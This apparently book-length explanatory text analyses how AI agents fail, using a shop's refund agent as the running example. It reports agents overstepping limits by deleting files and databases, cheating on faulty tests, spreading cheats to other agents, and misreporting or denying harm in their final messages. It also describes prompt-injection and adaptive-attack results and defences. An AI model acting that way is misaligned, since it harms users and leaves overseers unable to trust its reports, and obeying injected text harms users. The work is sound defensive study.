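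Slips are unintended and violations are deliberate, so both categories depend on intent. An investigator can ask a clerk what they meant to do, but it isn't clear that a language model has intentions in the same sense, and its own account is poor evidence either way. In the rebuilds, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. On this view, calling an agent's error a slip or a violation is only a metaphor.

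A good way to sort errors is by what prevents them, which requires no claim about the agent's mind. Wang, Alam and colleagues did this for 208 harmful sessions. They stopped each session just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step five more times, then repeated this with a single change to what the model saw. They counted a change as removing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note in the same place did not do so.

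| Result | Sessions out of 208 |
|---|---|
| Harm fell when the task no longer asked for the step or pressed for it | 63 |
| Harm fell after a warning, whether it came early or late | 53 |
| Harm fell when the user repeated the rule | 32 |
| Harm continued whatever changed, even with a warning just beforehand | 42 |
| Harm rarely recurred, even with no change | 14 |

Some sessions had several causes, and the table leaves out a few less common causes. The cases roughly match the human categories. The 14 that rarely recurred behave like slips. The 53 that a warning prevented behave like mistakes, and some of the 32 in which a reminder helped may be lapses. The 42 in which nothing helped look most like violations, and all but five of these came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An organization that relies on warnings would do better with one of the other models.

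This sorting method is practical but incomplete. Another 34 sessions fitted none of the study's categories, and the method can't distinguish an agent that disregards a danger from one that reads about it but doesn't understand it. That distinction hardly matters for permissions, because more information wouldn't help either agent, so the shop has to restrict the action itself.

Misalignment is a harder case because an agent with its own goals might behave well whenever it suspects a test. A change that appeared to prevent the harm might only have made the agent suspect one. Its intentions would then matter, because they would determine what it did when nobody was testing it.

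### What goes wrong in everyday programming

Incident reports cover only failures that became news. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined more ordinary failures in 20,574 logged sessions between programmers and their agents. They used a language model to extract and label 16,118 episodes in which the programmer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these episodes to be genuine.

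Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, misread what the programmer wanted in 27%, misreported their own work in 23%, and overreached in 10%. An episode could have more than one label. Operational errors, such as malformed commands, are the closest category to slips and appeared in only 3% of episodes. They are also the easiest for an agent to notice. Among episodes with a visible resolution, agents corrected about a fifth of their operational errors without help, compared with 3% of errors overall.

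The 38% figure may include lapses and misunderstandings as well as deliberate disregard, because in most cases the logs show only that the agent received an instruction and didn't follow it. Some of the broken instructions were minor, such as a request to stop asking for confirmation. The data support treating the "clean up old branches" case as both a mistake and overreach, since agents also misread the programmer's intent in 39% of the episodes involving overreach.

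In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation or deleting unsaved work. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but overstepping authority may deserve more attention than its frequency alone would justify.

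Programmers also help keep the rate of serious damage low. Of the problems that visibly ended, 91% ended because a programmer objected. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents do longer jobs in the background. They also found that the overall rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but that a growing share of the remaining problems involved agents disobeying instructions or misreporting their work. Better technical skill evidently doesn't fix every kind of failure equally fast.

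### Overreach on harmless tasks

Several benchmarks test for overreach by giving agents harmless tasks with tempting ways to do more than was asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products tested deleted that file.

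The first test used 76 tasks in two versions, one of which spelled out what the user had authorised. For Claude Code running three models, the rate of overreach was between 0% and 4% with this text and between 16% and 21% without it. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the tasks used. In a larger set that also varied other features, the effect for one of the models shrank from 17 percentage points to about 3.

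This result differs from ROGUE-AI's, where repeating a rule did little good, probably because the two studies test different errors. Describing the boundary can help an agent that doesn't know where its authority ends. But an agent that runs a destructive test already believes it is inside the boundary, and needs to learn what the test will do.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 10,000 harmless tasks and recorded overreach in 19.5% of them. That rate measures how easily testers can provoke overreach, not how often it happens, because the software steered each agent toward the kinds of task on which it had already overreached and added pressure to the requests. The scoring was also strict, since any file that an agent added or removed without being asked counted as overreach, even if a user would not have minded.

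In both benchmarks, the framework, meaning the software around the model, affected overreach more than the model did. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands had the lowest overreach rate of the four frameworks in the first benchmark (1.1% of tasks) and the highest in *SNARE* (42.8%). The tasks, scoring and some settings differed between the benchmarks, so a shop can't pick the safer product from a published ranking.

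In routine programming jobs that involved managing files, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that an agent built on GPT-5 and the smolagents framework deleted files it shouldn't have in 24% of cases. Their paper, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, describes such errors as failures to control actions rather than failures of knowledge, and argues that agents need better tools, not better prompts. Their remedy cut misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands, but it combined new tools with new written guidelines, so the result doesn't show that the tools alone made the difference. Their definition of misbehaviour also includes reading more files than a job requires, which is much less serious than deleting one.

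### How the deployment shapes a failure

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, based on what observers could see rather than on guesses about intentions. These include boundary violations, in which the agent does more than the user asked, and the absence of any effective repair. The paper also records whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions or the agent worked alone between check-ins.

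All 12 kinds occurred in both settings, but in different forms. A user asked an image tool to make her portrait more professional, and it lightened her skin. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both are boundary violations, but the image tool's user could discard the picture, while the journalist had already paid.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure depends on the deployment as well as the model: how much the agent does between check-ins, whether a check comes before the step that matters, and whether anyone can reverse the result. In one of their cases, a programming agent at the company PocketOS was doing a routine job and had an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete production data, and the agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds. If the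 token had covered only domains, the agent's request to delete them would have been refused.

Their study compares reports rather than running the same model in different deployments, so it can't prove that the deployment was responsible. But experiments also suggest that the deployment matters. In the first overreach benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% to 27.7% of tasks, depending only on the framework. In the ROGUE-AI rebuilds, differences between situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2%. Reason's remark about the importance of the situation seems to hold for agents too.

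### What incident collections leave out

None of these collections can show how common each kind of failure is. People are more likely to write about a deleted database than about 200 wrong addresses. A user who loses family photographs may post about it the same day, while a company robbed by an attacker may keep quiet or not know about it, so the finding that 62 of 72 harmful incidents had no attacker could understate the share of attacks. The collections also don't count the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

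Coverage is incomplete as well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared 36 entries with "agent" in the title across their two databases and found only six incidents that appeared in both. Reports can also be wrong about who was at fault. According to one headline in the ROGUE-AI collection, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Of the 253 reports, 76 needed some correction.

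The shop can best use the databases as a list of things to test. It can recreate the relevant incidents with its own tools and see which ones its agent repeats. To estimate error rates, it needs its own log of the total number of tasks, every error, including those that did no damage, and what would have prevented each error.

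## Failures that happen together

An error log should also record when each error happened and which copy of the agent made it. Those details help to reveal correlated failures, which arise in four ways:

| Pattern | Example at the shop | What would interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent repeats an error | The agent misreads the returns policy and overpays on every similar request | Stopping the agent after a few similar errors |
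| Copies of one model fail on the same input | A misplaced decimal point in the price list makes every copy overpay | A limit on what all the copies together can pay |
| Different models share an error | The shop changes supplier, and the new agent misreads the same kind of photograph | A check that doesn't rely on a language model |
| An error spreads between agents | One copy splits a refund to avoid an approval limit, and others find the trick in shared notes | Restricting what agents can read from one another |

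Copies of an agent can fail together without communicating. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse and distinguish it from conformity, in which agents reinforce one another's errors. In their example, five fraud-detection agents are all variants of one model. Fraudsters find a wording that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Isolating the agents from one another would prevent conformity but not this failure.

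A single agent can also make similar mistakes many times. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an agent that failed 142 of 500 tasks. Although the system adapted after failures, 81% of them resembled at least one later failure, and about half resembled at least five. Software judged the resemblance from descriptions of the errors, so these were related mistakes rather than exact repeats. On *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, agents tended either to pass every check on a task or to fail at least four. This suggests that they misunderstood whole tasks rather than slipping on single steps. A shop that finds one wrong refund should therefore look for others like it before the agent processes more refunds.

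### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several components meant to back each other up, such as a flood that stops both of a plant's cooling pumps. Suppose each pump fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures, a share engineers call the beta factor, come from something that stops both. Both pumps then fail about one time in 10,000, or about 100 times as often as if the failures were independent. A third pump of the same kind would barely help, because the flood would stop that one too.

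Engineers look for common causes of failure by listing what components share, such as their design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. Copies of an agent share nearly everything, including the model, instructions, tools and price list, and they are often updated at the same time.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same job when one hands its work to the other. When both agents were copies of one Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the jobs where at least one failed. Using a different model for one of them made their failures less correlated, but taking that model from a different company didn't reduce the correlation further. Even with models from two companies, both agents failed on 79% of the jobs where at least one failed, compared with the roughly 23% expected if their failures were independent.

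Part of this link exists because the second agent works from whatever the first produces. When Grok 4.5, which failed on fewer than 2% of jobs, took over as the first agent, the second agent's failure rate fell from 37% to 6%. The 90% figure therefore probably overstates how often two copies would fail together if they worked separately.

### The same average, a different worst day

Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures. Imagine a company with 1,000 shops, each using one copy of an agent that corrupts the shop's database one day in 10,000. The company will have one corruption every ten days on average, whether the copies fail independently or all on the same day. But the pattern over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, is very different:

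| | Copies fail independently | Copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average corruptions per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one corruption | About 950 | 1 |
| Average corruptions per day in the worst 1% of days | 1.5 | 10 |
| Corruptions on the worst day | Probably 3 | 1,000 |

If each corruption costs $100,000, the company's expected loss is $10,000 a day either way. Its worst day would cost about $300,000 in one case and $100 million in the other, and CVaR reflects that difference.

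Shared failures also make a dangerous fleet look safe. The independent copies would cause about three corruptions in a month, so the company would soon know it had a problem, but the copies that fail together have a 99.7% chance of causing none in that time.

The company might then overestimate what that month proves. In a month, 1,000 copies accumulate 30,000 days of work. By the rule of three, 30,000 days without a failure would rule out a failure rate above one day in 10,000, but only if the copies fail independently. If they all fail together, the company has only 30 days of evidence, and the true rate could be as high as one day in ten.

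### The effective number of agents

A company might run ten copies of an agent on the same question and take a vote. The benefit depends on ρ, the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each of N agents has errors with variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For independent agents, it would be σ²/N. The number of independent agents that would do equally well is therefore:

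N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

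Begin and colleagues tested small open models on questions with one true and one false answer. They also had copies of Llama 3.1 trade in a simulated prediction market, in which bets move a price that serves as the group's forecast. The market was right 66% to 70% of the time whether it had 5 traders or 40, while an agent answering alone was right 70% of the time.

Preference optimization, which trains a model on the answers people prefer, seems to be one cause of the correlation. In a model with 70 billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 68% to 78% but also raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation in the market from 0.60 to 0.44 with no apparent loss of accuracy. Assigning roles is worth doing, but at a correlation of 0.44, ten copies would still be equivalent to only about two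 independent ones.

Consistency is desirable in a single agent, but it makes copies fail together. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, two copies will both fail on 16% of tasks. If the agent instead always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both copies will fail on 40%.

The effective number is useful for judging votes, but like accuracy, it is based on an average and can hide a rare disaster. Suppose ten copies each make an ordinary error on 1% of days, independently, and on one day in 10,000 something makes all ten fail. Their correlation is only about 0.01, so the formula treats them as 9.2 independent agents. A company that relied on this figure would be unprepared for all ten failing at once.

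### Errors that different models share

Using models from several suppliers makes failures more independent, but only partly. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between different models, so ten agents count as about 2.2 independent agents instead of 1.4.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the best model from each supplier may therefore bring less variety than it seems to.

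Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. A tempting wrong option would attract people too. A mistake in the answer key also makes two correct models look wrong in the same way, which would affect accurate models most. The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about real events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from earlier research that didn't use the same questions.

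The contrast is probably too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. Part of the 0.77 may therefore come from events nobody could foresee rather than from a flaw the models share.

A company could instead try to choose models that are less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to do this with 38 models. To measure how similar the models' replies were, they compressed pairs of replies to the same open-ended prompts, since replies with similar patterns compress better together than apart. After they removed the effects of length and character frequency, models with less similar replies shared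 slightly fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen this way gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The improvement is modest, but the method needs no answer key, so a company could try it cheaply.

Most of this evidence comes from answers to questions rather than actions. *ProbeAgent* (2026) grouped 1,244 agent failures and found specific errors that persisted when the model or the surrounding software changed. A second supplier is worth having, but the shop shouldn't multiply the two agents' failure rates as if they were independent.

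### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to tailor the program to the test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

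Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record that showed their teammates' programs and labelled those that passed the tests "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating program labelled this way, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest programs. Testing an agent alone would have badly underestimated how likely it was to cheat in a team.

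Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when a note said an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the record cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the record of even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test.

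Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the cheater was planted to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the rate to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

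The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, although by the rule of three it might still cheat up to about 3.6% of the time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results show that cheating can spread quickly but don't measure how often it starts in ordinary work.

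Reading and writing the shop's shared notes should each require its own permission. If one copy splits a $90 refund to stay under a $50 approval limit and the log lists both halves as paid, other copies may treat the log as approval. The shop could let each copy see what the others paid, but not how they did it. It could also hide rejected work, a remedy Vaid proposes testing.

### Waymo's freeway ban

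Waymo's driverless taxis had a fleet-wide problem in November 2026. On November 5, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were forming a blockade. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

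On average, the cars appear to be much safer than human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The DMV's judgement is consistent with this, because the incidents it cited caused no collisions or injuries and so aren't included in a count of injury crashes. An average over all roads also can't show how the cars behave where people are working on a freeway.

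Three cars might enter the same closure because each misreads it in the same way, or because later cars follow the first. In either case, taking one car off the road would not stop the others from making the same error. The DMV instead withdrew permission for freeway driving from the whole fleet, while Waymo could keep serving city streets. The order covered only California, but the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

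If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers holds on freeways, the ban will put passengers who switch to ordinary taxis at greater risk. A ban only on stretches with roadworks would have added less risk. But according to the DMV, the closure incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", which gave the agency a reason to go further.

### Limits on the whole fleet

A limit on each agent doesn't adequately protect a company whose agents can fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each can refund up to $500 a day. That is enough for a busy day at one shop, but if a faulty price list affects every copy, together they could refund $500,000 in a day.

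The company can set a fleet limit far below the sum of the individual limits. If each copy pays an average of $15 a day with a standard deviation of $60, the fleet pays about $15,000 a day. If the shops' refunds are independent, high refunds at some shops largely offset low refunds at others, and the total has a standard deviation of about $1,900. A fleet limit of $25,000 would almost never interrupt ordinary business, but it would cut the worst day's loss from $500,000 to $25,000.

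Such a limit will sometimes block legitimate work. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle, customers of all 1,000 shops may claim refunds on the same day, and some will have to wait until a person raises the limit. That delay seems acceptable, since a recall and a faulty price list can look the same to software that only counts refunds.

The same approach works for other permissions. The company could cap the number of customer records that all copies together can read in an hour, or let only a few copies make bulk edits at the same time. Enforcing these limits requires a component that monitors every copy's actions and can stop them all. The limits matter even more against attackers, because an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others and may transfer to other models.

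When independent shops rent the same agent, none of them can see the total across all the shops, so the supplier or the payment company would have to set the fleet limit. Each agent still needs its own limits, because a fleet limit can't make a single disastrous action acceptable.

### Whether shared errors are easier to fix

One argument for wanting agents to fail in the same way is that shared errors can be easier to find and correct. A manager of 1,000 clerks may have to find and correct different bad habits in each of them, but if 1,000 copies of an agent share an error, one incident can reveal it and one correction can remove it everywhere. Waymo could stop all its freeway rides within days, which nobody could do with human taxi drivers.

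This argument works best when the first failure comes well before the rest and does little harm. If a customer at one shop reports an overpayment, the company can correct the instructions before the other shops receive a similar request. But a faulty price list may reach every copy at once, and the company would then learn of the error only after all of them had made it. A fleet limit stops the losses while someone finds the cause.

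Finding a shared error doesn't guarantee that the fix will work. Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, as ABC News reports, but cars entered another closure in November. Before the cars can return, the DMV now requires evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones. A faulty correction can also make every copy of a system fail together if it reaches them all at once, which is a reason to update a few copies first. When models from different companies share an error, no single company can fix it for all of them.

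The argument is therefore stronger for some permissions than for others. For small refunds, the company might reasonably prefer an agent whose copies all make the same errors, because the first few failures cost little and show what to fix. For bulk deletions without a backup, the first shared failure could destroy every shop's records, and correcting the agent afterwards wouldn't bring them back.

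## Susceptibility to manipulation

The failure rates discussed so far describe accidents, where nobody chooses requests because an agent gets them wrong. An attacker looks for those requests and sends only them, to as many copies of the agent as possible.

If a vandal finds a wording that makes agent B corrupt the shop's database every time, the expected loss on the vandal's request is $100,000, even though corruptions cost only $10 per task on average. The rarity of the failure no longer protects the shop, so the loss is limited by how much damage the agent's permissions allow before someone notices.

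### Direct manipulation and prompt injection

In direct manipulation, the attacker is the person talking to the agent. A customer might pose as a manager, or keep pressing until the agent pays a refund the policy doesn't cover. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Both attacks exploit software that mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text. A model should obey its developer and its user, and treat everything else it reads as inert data, as *AutoPI* (2026) puts it. But the model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that it can't reliably identify where each instruction came from.

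The shop's agent is open to both kinds of attack. It should never follow instructions on a courier's tracking page, but it can't ignore instructions from customers, such as "please refund my kettle". If an attacker takes control, the agent still has its own valid login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. A manipulated agent can therefore do anything the gateway's rules allow.

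### Why repeated attempts matter

The usual measure of this weakness is the attack success rate, the share of attempted manipulations that make the agent do what the attacker wants. A low rate can be misleading because the attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, this chance is about 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. For much the same reason, Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in security.

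Repeating an attack helps an attacker less than the formula implies, because real attempts are not independent. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If an agent always falls for an attack in one task out of 200 and never in the others, its attack success rate is 0.5%, but repeating the attack will never succeed on the other 199. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

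Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more effective. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with a fixed attack and then adapting it. Three of the agents show how far the results can depart from the formula, in either direction:

| Agent | Success on the first attempt | What 64 independent attempts would give | Actual success within 64 attempts |
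|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

A shop that compared only first attempts would have chosen GPT-5.5 over Sonnet 5, even though a persistent attacker could manipulate GPT-5.5 on twice as many tasks.

Attacks that sought only to influence the agent's answer succeeded 41% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5. Attacks that required the agent to change something succeeded 8% and 29% of the time against those two models, and 59% to 91% of the time against the other five agents. With either Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5, the shop should expect an attacker to corrupt a reply more easily than to trigger an edit.

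### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week public competition in prompt injection with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

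Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results by scenario are less reassuring, because participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

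Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Attacks didn't always work again on the model they had originally succeeded against, but on the Claude and GPT models they did at least half the time.

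An attacker can therefore practise on a rented copy of the same model, or on a different one, and approach the shop only with an attack that already works, so the shop might never see a failed attempt. Switching suppliers would offer limited protection if the attacker had practised on a robust model.

More capable models were not reliably safer, so a shop can't infer a model's resistance to attack from its accuracy. The correlation between a model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more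 than its general ability.

The competition made some things easier for attackers than they would be in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked suppliers to turn off additional filters. But participants had to succeed in a single turn, whereas a customer can keep trying over a long conversation. The percentages are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often attacks on a shop would succeed.

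### Newer models and stronger attackers

Newer models have done much better on some tests. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test programming agents in July 2026, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The testers ran each one ten times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results:

| Agent and setting | Attack success rate |
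|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where software checks each action | 0 of 720 attempts for each model |
| The latest Claude models without those safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

Most of Claude's resistance here seems to come from the models themselves, since attacks almost never succeeded even without the extra checks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test, so this figure may be out of date.

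None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If they were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% by the rule of three. But they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are much alike. If each scenario counts as only one attempt, the limit is about 4%. Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had prepared the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it was testing. Willison (2026) said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but asked for more independent confirmation.

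Later tests have been less favourable. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attackers manipulated Sonnet 5 on 31% of tasks. *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's comparison of 22 models on long office tasks, reports attack success rates of 10.0% for both Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 91.4% for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and the margins of error are a few percentage points. Even so, the gap between 0.09% and 10% is too large for a shop to treat either figure as a fixed property of the model, since the tasks, attacks and surrounding software all differed.

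An agent's resistance to manipulation also depends on the strength of the attacker. The Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent models fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition. It then tests seven models against an automated attacker that could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after all 320. Three models with downloadable weights, including Kimi K3, resisted in only 1%.

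An attacker powered by weaker Gemini models never beat Argon within 150 attempts, but one powered by Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios. An agent can therefore become less safe without changing, because attackers may get better models after it is tested. Kurakin and colleagues asked for unrelated but harmless actions and turned off the Gemini models' external defences, so a deployed agent might do better against an attacker who wants something obviously harmful.

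Suppliers train their models on successful attacks to make them more resistant, but the number of attacks is a poor measure of that training. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks collected by two automated tools. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks fell for as many as 19 of 40 difficult tests, while the copy trained on 4,282 fell for at most 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection contained many rewordings of the same few tricks. The test was small, but it suggests that the shop would learn more by asking a supplier how many different techniques the testers used, whether they could adapt, and how many attempts they had.

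### Limiting combinations of rights

Nobody can guarantee that every attack will fail, so it is safer to also limit the harm a successful attack can do. Many serious attacks need the agent to have several permissions at once. For example, an attacker can steal customer data this way only if the agent reads untrusted content, which can carry the attacker's instructions, has access to the data, and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the agent lacks any one of the three, this kind of theft fails even if the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

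Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to harmful actions. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only with a person's approval or some other reliable check. Approval may be weaker than it sounds, since people often click through warnings, as Meta acknowledges and Anthropic's study of human approval also suggests.

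Willison thinks the easiest permission to remove is usually the one that lets data out. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answer, but they have fewer ways to send private data to an attacker. The limit doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack.

Other designs restrict how untrusted text can influence an agent's actions. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a safeguard for agents that pass work to one another. On one benchmark, no attack succeeded. On another, the agents' average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent separately. That would be a small loss in exchange for the protection if it also worked against adaptive attackers.

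### The shop agent's rights

The shop's agent has all three of Meta's properties. It reads strangers' messages, looks up private orders, and can send replies, pay refunds and edit records. The shop can break up the combination differently for each job:

| Job | What makes it risky | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about an order | A message could make the agent send one customer's data to another | The agent can read only the logged-in customer's orders and reply only to that customer |
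| Pay a refund | A message could make the agent pay a false claim | Software pays only the original card, up to a cap, and a clerk approves anything more |
| Merge duplicate records | Text from a customer could make the agent delete or alter records in bulk | The agent sees only names, dates and other fields in a fixed format, with free text removed |
| Summarise complaints for the manager | A complaint could distort the summary | The agent can't send anything outside or change any record |

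A customer who asks about an order already has a right to the data in the reply. The gateway has to take the customer's identity from the login token, because a manipulated agent could supply a false identity. If the agent can also browse the web, the shop should prevent it from visiting addresses it has composed itself, as Meta recommends for a travel assistant. Otherwise the agent could send data out by putting it in an address, without writing to anyone.

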